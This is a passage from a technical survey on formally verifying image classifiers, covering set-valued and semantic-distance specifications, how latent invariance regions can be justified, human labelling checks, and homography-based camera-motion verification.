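For classes, the simplest change is to split the region where the correct label changes. For the arrow signs from 0 to 60 degrees, the engineer requires "ahead" below 45 degrees and "turn right" above, instead of "ahead" throughout, and runs the verifier on each part separately. The classifier that switches at 70 degrees passed the invariance specification but fails this one.

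In practice, no trained network satisfies a strict split exactly. The classifier's scores change continuously with the angle, so the scores for "ahead" and "turn right" would have to be equal at exactly 45 degrees in every kind of light. The engineer can instead accept either answer in a band around the border. This makes the specification *set-valued*, meaning that it assigns a set of acceptable outputs to each latent vector.

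Some images have no correct label. For these, the specification should require *abstention*, a separate output that means "can't tell". The table gives such a specification for the arrow signs, with invented thresholds for the light.

| Rotation | Lighting | Accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 degrees | Above 0.2 | "Ahead" |
| 40 to 50 degrees | Above 0.2 | "Ahead" or "turn right" |
| 50 to 60 degrees | Above 0.2 | "Turn right" |
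| 0 to 60 degrees | 0.05 to 0.2 | Whatever is accepted in good light, or "can't tell" |
| 0 to 60 degrees | Below 0.05 | "Can't tell" |

In each row, a verifier has to prove that the highest score among the accepted outputs is above the highest score among the others, which requires no new theory. Kaulen and colleagues report that the competition's format already allows alternatives joined by "or".

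The band must be wide enough to cover all uncertainty about the label. If the generator draws arrows up to 3 degrees away from the requested angle, the band must run at least from 42 to 48 degrees. If the camera can also lean by up to 10 degrees, so that signs mounted at different angles can look the same in the image, the band must run from 32 to 58. A classifier can switch between the two answers at random inside the band and still pass, so a certificate with a wider band proves less. Allowing abstention also weakens the certificate, because a classifier that never reads a sign would pass if "can't tell" were acceptable everywhere.

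These specifications rely on a latent coordinate that has a meaning, such as rotation. Most latent coordinates have none, and the border between two classes is then an unknown curved surface. An engineer could cut the region into small boxes and label each one, but would need to know that all the images in a box share a label, which invariance specifications also require.

### Counting some mistakes as worse than others

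Specifications can also allow for mistakes that matter little. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, argue that a driving system may confuse a dog with a cat but not a tree with another car. They assign a distance d(i, j) to each pair of classes and limit the expected distance between the classifier's answer and the true class i:

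Σ d(i, j) P(j | x) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all classes j, P(j | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class j, and ε is now a limit on the expected distance.

Suppose the distance from "truck" to "car" is 0.1, the distance from "truck" to "bird" is 0.9, and the limit on the expected distance is 0.23. For a picture of a truck, a classifier that gives "car" 90% and "truck" 10% has an expected distance of 0.09 and passes, although its top answer is wrong. A classifier that gives "truck" 70% and "bird" 30% has the right top answer but fails, because its expected distance is 0.27.

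Ordinary verifiers handle properties that are linear in the scores, and probabilities are not. Each probability is e^(y_j) divided by the sum of all such terms, where y_j is the score of class j. Multiplying the inequality by that sum, which is always positive, gives

Σ e^(y_j) (d(i, j) − ε) ≤ 0.

Qin and colleagues then bound each exponential below by its own curve and above by a straight line, which turns the check into a standard optimisation problem.

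They tested this on CIFAR-10's small colour images with pixel noise, taking the distances from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The property was provable for 93.5% of the test images with one network and 84.3% with another of similar accuracy. For noise of up to 6/255, the share proved was within 0.9 percentage points of the share that withstood an attack, so the method missed few provable cases.

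This specification still assumes that the true class i is fixed over the whole region, but violating that assumption matters less. If a truck turns into a car somewhere in the region, the correct answer "car" is at a distance of 0.1 from "truck" and passes. If the truck turns into a bird, the correct answer fails. The distances also have to reflect the task. Signs for speed limits of 30 and 80 are close in meaning, but confusing them can be fatal.

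### A network in place of the label oracle

When nobody can write the label as a function of the latent variables, another network can supply it, as the stop-sign detector does in Xie and colleagues' neuro-symbolic verification. If g is this specification network and f is the classifier, the property to prove is f(G(z)) = g(G(z)) for every z in the region.

If a verifier proves this equality, f is wrong on exactly the images where g is wrong. If g mislabels 1% of the images in the region, f mislabels the same 1%. The proof can still be useful if g is too slow for a car or needs a sensor that the car lacks. In practice, the specification should require equality only where g's leading score is ahead by some margin, because two networks never switch class at exactly the same point.

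Training a specification network for every concept takes labelled data. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, instead use CLIP, a model already trained on a large collection of captioned pictures. CLIP turns images and sentences into vectors, so that the vectors of a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. To measure how strongly a picture shows wheels, they average the vectors of several captions about wheels and compare the result with the picture's vector.

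With such measurements, an engineer can write rules in words. In one of their examples, if a picture shows "metallic" and "wheels" but not "ears", the classifier must answer "truck" or "car". This is a set-valued specification whose accepted answers depend on the image, and it doesn't require any latent coordinate to have a meaning. Another rule works in reverse, requiring the picture to show wheels more strongly than ears if the classifier answers "truck".

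Mangal and colleagues say that the strength of a concept should ideally match the ground truth, and their method depends on how closely it does. The proofs are about vectors in CLIP's space rather than images, so they may cover vectors that no image produces. To apply the proofs to the classifier under test, the researchers fit an affine map from its internal vectors to CLIP's, and any errors in that map carry over to the proofs.

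Using one network to check another leads to a regress. If CLIP checks whether a classifier is right, something else has to check CLIP, and a third network would need a fourth to check it. At some point, people or measuring instruments have to do the checking.

The regress is less of a problem if each network in the chain has an easier task than the one before it. For example, detecting wheels in a picture may be easier, and easier to test on photographs, than deciding whether the vehicle is a truck.

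## How an invariance region can be justified

A verifier's proof applies to whatever region somebody gives it. To use the certificate as evidence about a real camera, an engineer needs an argument with three premises, stated here for a region Z with the specified label y:

1. *Soundness*: the proof is correct, so f(G(z)) = y for every z in Z.
2. *Label*: every realistic image from Z has the correct label y.
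3. *Coverage*: Z contains the variation that the engineer names. For every photograph that the camera could take under that variation, some z in Z gives the same image.

If all three hold, the network is right on every photograph that shows the variation.

The label premise leaves out unrealistic images because a wrong answer on an image that never occurs does no harm. The coverage premise is too strict as written, since no generator reproduces photographs exactly. A close match is enough if the proof also covers small pixel changes to each generated image, as Ma and colleagues' method does.

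Widening a region makes it more plausible that the region covers the intended variation, but less plausible that every image in it has the same correct label. Suppose the engineer specifies the variation as "signs tilted by up to 30 degrees either way". A box from −10 to 30 degrees leaves out signs tilted more than 10 degrees to the left. A box from −30 to 60 degrees includes them, but it also includes some "turn right" signs, which need a different label.

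In this example, the label holds by definition on the named variation, because every arrow within 30 degrees of upright means "ahead". Soundness and coverage are then enough to make a correct claim about those signs. The engineer still needs the label premise for the "turn right" signs that the wider box adds.

Better software and a second verifier can support soundness. The other two premises are about pictures, and supporting them takes other kinds of evidence.

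### Faces, traffic signs and rendered objects

Hanspal and Lomuscio's study is a good test case because they prove a large share of their queries and also measure whether their regions capture the intended variation. Their five datasets contain photographed faces, traffic signs, three-dimensional objects, handwritten digits and clothing. They rotated, scaled and tilted cut-out traffic signs, changed their brightness or colour, and blended them into city scenes. They rendered the objects from computer models at different distances and angles. They therefore knew which variation each sign or object image showed.

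Each segment query covered the line segment between the encodings of two pictures that differ in the intended way, such as a face and its mirror image. For the face classifiers, the paper compared its own method, which verifies only the classifier's later layers, with the older one, which includes the decoder in the proof. It tested the older method with three decoders of different sizes.

| Pictures | Segments proved out of 100, decoder in the proof | Segments proved out of 100, Hanspal and Lomuscio's method |
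|---|---|---|
| Faces, 64 pixels wide | 61, 64 and 0 | 88 to 99 |
| Faces, 128 pixels wide | 59, 66 and 0 | 95 to 96 |
| Traffic signs | Not tried | 93 to 96 |
| Rendered objects | Not tried | 92 to 94 |

The verifier proved none of the segments with the largest decoder, which made the most realistic pictures of the three by Fréchet distance. It found counterexamples on 42 segments for the smaller faces and 21 for the larger faces, and left the rest undecided. A better generator can make coverage more plausible but also make a proof harder to get.

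The two methods prove slightly different properties because each encoder arranges its latent space differently, so a segment between the same two faces passes through different images. The higher share in the last column is therefore not evidence that the classifier handles more real head positions correctly. Hanspal and Lomuscio's method is also sound only if it inverts the encoding layer precisely enough, and for one of their two designs somebody has to check the layer's weights to confirm this.

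They propose two validity metrics. The first is for segments. They encode pictures with intermediate amounts of a transformation and measure how far each encoding lies from the segment that joins the encodings of the two extremes. They divide this distance by the square root of the number of latent coordinates to compare latent spaces of different sizes.

The second metric is for axis regions, which vary coordinates that training has tied to named attributes. For a picture with a known attribute, it is the highest value among the wrong attribute coordinates divided by the value of the right one. For continuous changes such as viewing angle, it compares variances instead. Lower scores are better on both metrics. Trained encoders scored low on the first metric for most queries, well below an untrained baseline. Training the attribute coordinates lowered the second metric from near 1.

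Both metrics relate to coverage, and neither directly tests whether the label is correct. Suppose an encoder maps every arrow sign to the exact position for its rotation on a segment from 0 to 60 degrees. The first metric is then 0, the best possible score, and the second is also 0 if only the rotation coordinate responds to rotation. Yet the label "ahead" is wrong on a quarter of the segment.

The first metric also shows how approximate coverage can be. In a latent space with 256 coordinates, a score of 0.3 corresponds to a distance of 0.3 × √256 = 4.8. The proof covers only the segment, so it gives no guarantee for a photograph whose encoding lies 4.8 away.

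They support the label premise by looking at decoded pictures. The object's class stayed the same more consistently along the coordinates that training had tied to an attribute than along the others. They don't report how often the class stayed the same, and the pictures they show start from a single image per dataset.

A likely explanation is that Hanspal and Lomuscio balanced each dataset so that every class had enough examples of the variation, which encourages the model to learn a tilt coordinate that works the same way for every sign. But in larger latent spaces, they found it harder to get good images and distinct attributes while keeping the class constant.

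### Limits taken from the data

Hanspal and Lomuscio choose how far an attribute coordinate may vary by using limits that contain most of the data. These limits keep each coordinate at an ordinary value, though the corners of a box, where every coordinate is at its limit, can still be extreme. The limits don't ensure that the label stays correct, because the data usually contain every class. For example, a range of rotations that covers 95% of arrow signs on the road probably includes both "ahead" and "turn right".

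In AuditAI, a framework for checking networks before deployment, Bharadhwaj and colleagues certify a range of one latent coordinate around each training picture and then combine these ranges into one. The combined range runs from the average lower end minus one standard deviation to the average upper end plus one standard deviation. The user encodes each new photograph and checks whether its coordinate lies in the combined range.

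This check can accept photographs far from any certified value. Suppose half of the training pictures have the value −3 and half have 3, and each certified range extends 0.5 either way. The combined range runs from −3.5 to 3.5. A photograph at 0 passes, although the nearest certified value is 2.5 away.

The radius of the individual ranges is a separate choice. Bharadhwaj and colleagues express it as a percentage of a nominal value, which is 0.02 for ImageNet and 2.0 for faces, towers and chest X-rays. They retrained the classifier for each radius and reported the share of test images it could certify. For 100 ImageNet classes at the full nominal radius, it could certify only 11% of test images.

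Bharadhwaj and colleagues also tested the generated X-rays by showing Mechanical Turk workers pairs of one real and one generated image and asking which was real. They used 2,000 generated images per radius. Up to a radius of 1.0, the workers were right about half the time, as if guessing. From 4.0 upwards, the workers were right more than 70% of the time, and the researchers advise against reporting certificates for such radii.

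That study measures how real the images look to people who aren't necessarily radiologists. A generated X-ray of healthy lungs would pass even if the specification required the output "pneumonia". A second check, which comes closer to testing the label, used a separate pneumonia classifier, trained on real X-rays, to classify 1,000 generated X-rays for each of four radii.

| Latent radius | Test X-rays with a pneumonia certificate | Generated X-rays that the separate classifier got right |
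|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 85% |
| 1.0 | 88% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 76% | 81% |
| 2.0 | 57% | 75% |

The last column gives some reason to doubt a premise about every image in a region, although Bharadhwaj and colleagues take it as a sign that the generated images are highly reliable. Some of the errors are probably the separate classifier's own, but its accuracy falls by ten points as the radius grows, so some images probably lose the requested condition or stop looking like real X-rays. Radiologists would have to read them to find out which.

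In the face experiments, where the classifier detects eyeglasses, Bharadhwaj and colleagues kept the latent code for eyeglasses fixed while they varied pose and expression. This is a sensible way to keep the label correct, as long as no other coordinate affects whether the glasses are visible.

In a test that bears on coverage, they also changed the brightness of real photographs of towers directly, instead of through the generator. Of 1,000 images certified at a radius of 0.5, they counted 96 as vulnerable to such changes, and at a radius of 1.5 they counted 85. So for nearly one certified image in ten, the latent range may not cover the real change. The true share could be lower, because they identified vulnerable images with a bounding method, and loose bounds can make a safe image look unsafe.

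### Limits set by what people recognise

An engineer can base the region on how much change people tolerate, rather than on the data. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) starts from the rule that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's. About 2,000 online participants saw photographs for 0.2 seconds each and chose between "car" and "not a car". Some photographs were unaltered, and the rest had one of eight changes, such as frost, blur, noise or a different brightness.

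Hu and colleagues score each altered photograph by how much the change degrades it:

visual change = 1 − VIF,

where VIF is an image quality measure that equals 1 for a perfect copy. If the change is invisible or improves the picture, the score is 0. They sort the photographs into intervals by this score and look for the point at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on unaltered photographs. That point is the limit for what they call *correctness-preservation*. A second limit, for *prediction-preservation*, marks where people's answers to altered and original photographs begin to diverge, and it doesn't require recorded labels.

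| Change | Correctness limit, ImageNet | Correctness limit, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |

People tolerated less degradation in CIFAR-10's tiny images. On ImageNet, the limits for the eight changes ranged from 0.48 for random colour shifts to 0.98 for blur. Hu and colleagues note that each combination of task, image source and type of change needs new human data. The limits seem stable within one combination, since refitting the curves to random subsets containing 60% of the images gave results that agreed with those from the full set.

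These limits are based on people's answers to the altered photographs, so they are more direct evidence about labels than percentiles are. But they describe average accuracy. If people are right about 95% of unaltered photographs and an interval contains 250 answers, a drop to 93% in that interval would not be statistically significant, so the limit could include the interval. The network must also be at least as accurate on altered photographs as on unaltered ones, but only on average, so it can still make mistakes on individual photographs.

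None of the eight changes turns the object into something else. A frosted car is still a car, and people mislabel it only when they can't see it well enough. But a latent region can also contain images in which a car gradually becomes a van. VIF is meant for changes that resemble fading and added noise, so it doesn't suit changes of that kind.

One could adapt the method by replacing the visual change score with the distance moved along a latent coordinate, then finding the distance at which people's answers begin to differ from the starting label. This would give one limit for many photographs, and a limit that suits the average photograph would be too wide for those much closer to a class border.

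### Regions learned from pairs of pictures

A generator can also learn from examples which changes to allow. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use pairs of pictures (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x, for example the same scene in different light. Their generator g takes both a latent vector z and the picture x. The images it can make from x form the *perturbation set*

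S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

They define two properties of such a set:

- *Necessary subset*: S(x) has this property for a pair (x, x̃), with approximation error at most δ, if some x′ in S(x) satisfies d(x′, x̃) < δ. Here d is a distance between images, such as the mean squared error.
- *Sufficient likelihood*: this applies to a version of S(x) that draws z at random from a distribution p_ε over the same ball. It has the property for a pair (x, x̃), with likelihood at least δ, if the average of p_θ(x̃) over z is at least δ. Here θ = g(z, x), and p_θ is a probability distribution over images whose parameters the generator supplies.

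The necessary subset property is the coverage premise for a single pair, with a tolerance δ. It does not limit what else the set may contain. Wong and Kolter note that pixel-noise balls have zero error by this measure, and the set of all possible images would too, even though it contains images of every class.

The likelihood property penalises a set that is too large, because probability assigned to irrelevant images isn't available for x̃. But the penalty can be tiny. If 1% of the generator's probability moves to images of another class, the likelihood of x̃ falls by at most 1%.

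The recorded pairs support the label premise here because both photographs in a pair show the same scene, so its objects have the same labels in each. For images between and beyond the recorded pairs, it is still an assumption that the label stays constant.

Wong and Kolter measured both properties on three datasets. For rotated, shifted and skewed digits, the closest image in the set had an error of 0.11, and an average image had an error of 0.54. For scenes in different light, the errors were 0.006 and 0.049. Computing these errors on pairs that the generator has never seen tests coverage better than computing them on the training pairs.

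They also prove that training a conditional variational autoencoder, a generator of this kind, leads to both properties. The core of the proof for the necessary subset property is an averaging argument. For a given pair, the encoder produces a distribution of latent vectors. Suppose the decoder's squared error averages e over that distribution. Among the vectors that make up 95% of it, at least one must have an error of e/0.95 or less, because otherwise the average would exceed e.

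The theorem also gives the radius within which such a vector must lie:

ε = Br + √(K₁ + K₂ + … + K_k).

Here k is the number of latent coordinates, and each K_i limits how far the encoder's distribution in coordinate i can be from the distribution that training pulls it towards. The constant B depends on the K_i, and r is the radius that contains 95% of a standard normal distribution.

Hanspal and Lomuscio cite this theorem to support their local regions, but it applies to much larger ones. Even if every K_i shrinks to zero, the radius ε approaches r, which is about 6.8 for 32 coordinates. When Hanspal and Lomuscio let all 32 coordinates vary at once, the widest box they could prove had a half-width of 0.01, and only for fewer than 10% of the queries. Every point of that box is within 0.06 of the centre, and the theorem's error bound is useless at such a small radius. Their decoder also receives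 only a latent vector, which has to describe the whole picture, while Wong and Kolter's latent vector describes only the change.

### A validator inside the query

An engineer can keep the region and narrow the specification instead, requiring the label y only on images that a validator or density model accepts. If a(x) is the model's score for an image and τ is the threshold, the property becomes

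f(G(z)) = y for every z in Z with a(G(z)) ≥ τ.

Abu Zaid and colleagues' flow model limits the query to typical images in this way. This does very little to support the label premise, because that premise never applied to unrealistic images. A clear image of a sign from the wrong class still passes, like the house numbers in Riccio and Tonella's study that no longer matched their labels.

The condition also reduces coverage, because the proof no longer applies to real photographs that the validator rejects. If the engineer limits the query to the most typical 1% of images, as Abu Zaid and colleagues did in one test, the other 99% of ordinary images get no guarantee from the proof.

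A looser threshold might reject only one ordinary image in a thousand. A camera that takes 20 images a second would then produce one outside the guarantee about every 50 seconds. The engineer can handle these images by running the same validator in the car and switching to a fallback whenever it rejects one. The validator must be fast enough to run in the car and must give the same scores there as in the proof.

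A density model trained only on "ahead" signs would reject at least some "turn right" signs, which would help ensure that the label is correct. But the edge of its accepted set would then determine what counts as "ahead", and somebody would have to check that this edge lies at 45 degrees in all lighting conditions.

### Showing people a sample

The engineer can also draw n latent vectors at random from the region and have people label the resulting images. If a share p of the region's images has changed class, the chance that people find no class change in the sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.3%, this chance is about 5%. So if people find no class change among 1,000 images, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the region's images have changed class.

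The limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes three million images. At two seconds per image, one person would need about 70 days without a break to check them. Even that would not establish the label premise, which requires that no realistic image has changed class.

The 0.3% figure for class changes applies to images drawn in the same way as the sample. If the deployed camera encounters some parts of the region up to 50 times as often as the random draws do, class changes could make up as much as 50 × 0.3%, or 15%, of the photographs that fall in the region.

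The limit also applies only to the region that the engineer sampled. If the 1,000 images are split evenly among 100 regions, each region has only ten. Ten images without a class change show only that less than 26% of the images in that region change class. Images on which people disagree have to count as class changes, or the calculation doesn't hold.

Looking at images works much better when the region has only one dimension. The engineer can line up 100 images in order along a segment, and people would then miss a class change only if the class changed and changed back between two neighbouring images. This can't happen for the rotating arrow between 0 and 60 degrees, because the label changes only once, at 45. Checking 100 segments this way takes 10,000 images, which one person could label in under six hours at two seconds each. This check would have been a practical addition to Hanspal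 and Lomuscio's segment experiments.

### Replacing the generator with geometry

Sampling can't rule out a class change between two samples because nobody has a formula for how the label depends on the latent vector. For some transformations, there is at least an exact formula for the pixels. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, compute what a photograph of a flat surface would look like after the camera moved. A *homography*, a matrix of 3 by 3 numbers, maps each point in the old picture to its place in the new one:

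H = K (R − t nᵀ / d) K⁻¹.

K contains the camera's focal length and the centre of its picture. R and t describe how the camera turned and moved, n is the direction perpendicular to the surface, and d is the distance to it. If the camera only turns, t is zero and the formula no longer depends on the surface, so it holds for scenes of any shape. Turning the camera sideways by an angle ψ shifts the content at the centre of the picture by f tan ψ pixels, where f here is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 100 pixels, a turn of 5 degrees shifts it by 8.7 pixels.

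Durand and colleagues then sample each pixel's brightness at several camera positions and fit straight lines below and above the samples. They calculate how fast the brightness can change, and from that how far it could go beyond the lines between samples, and shift the lines by that much. The lines then enclose every possible value, and an ordinary verifier checks the network on that range.

Defining the region by camera motion removes much of the vagueness of a latent region. The transformation is known and its range is in degrees and metres, so an engineer can measure how much a camera mount shakes and certify that range. Coverage follows from optics as long as the surface is flat, nothing blocks the view and the lens distortion is known. The label is also easier to justify, because moving the camera doesn't change what a sign means.

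Coverage still has a gap at the edges of the picture, because a turned camera captures things that were outside the original photograph and the program has to fill them in. If the picture is 32 pixels wide and the focal length is also 32 pixels, a turn of 5 degrees leaves about three columns to fill. The filling affects how many pictures the verifier can certify. For turns of up to 2.5 degrees, it certified 34% of CIFAR-10 pictures with black filling and 42% with mirrored content.

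So far, Durand and colleagues have certified images only for small ranges of movement. For handwritten digits, they certified 76% of the pictures for sideways turns of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees and none for up to 10. For a classifier that detects whether a runway is visible, they certified 16% of the test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. For networks that recognise traffic signs, they tried six kinds of camera movement, of up to 5 degrees or 1 metre, and certified none of the pictures.

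A range can cross into another class even when the formula is exact. If the camera turns far enough, the runway leaves the picture and the correct label changes to "not visible". With camera roll, one picture can also have two correct labels, as with the leaning motorcycle.

Semantify-NN, a tool by Mohapatra and colleagues, certifies networks against colour changes and rotations. It measures hue on a scale from 0 to 6 that goes once around the colour wheel. On German traffic signs, one network provably kept its original class ahead of a randomly chosen rival for hue shifts that averaged 2.31, or about 139 degrees. Turning blue into red takes only 120 degrees. Blue discs give orders in Germany, while red usually marks a prohibition or a warning, so somebody has to decide whether a white arrow on a red disc still means "ahead".

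The proof method can also extend the certified set beyond the range the engineer chose. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of pictures in one pass, its guarantee also holds for every weighted average of those pictures. They point out that averages of one image in different rotations can look like another class. A single pass over a wide range of rotations could therefore guarantee a wrong answer on such an average, even if no rotation in the range changes the correct label. In their rotation experiments, they certify half a degree at a time, which keeps the averages close to real rotations.

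A known formula also makes the label easier to check, because it usually has only one or a few parameters. The engineer can show people a row of signs whose hue changes gradually and end the range before their answers start to differ. If the range has to extend further, the specification can require a different output beyond that point, as state-dependent specifications do.
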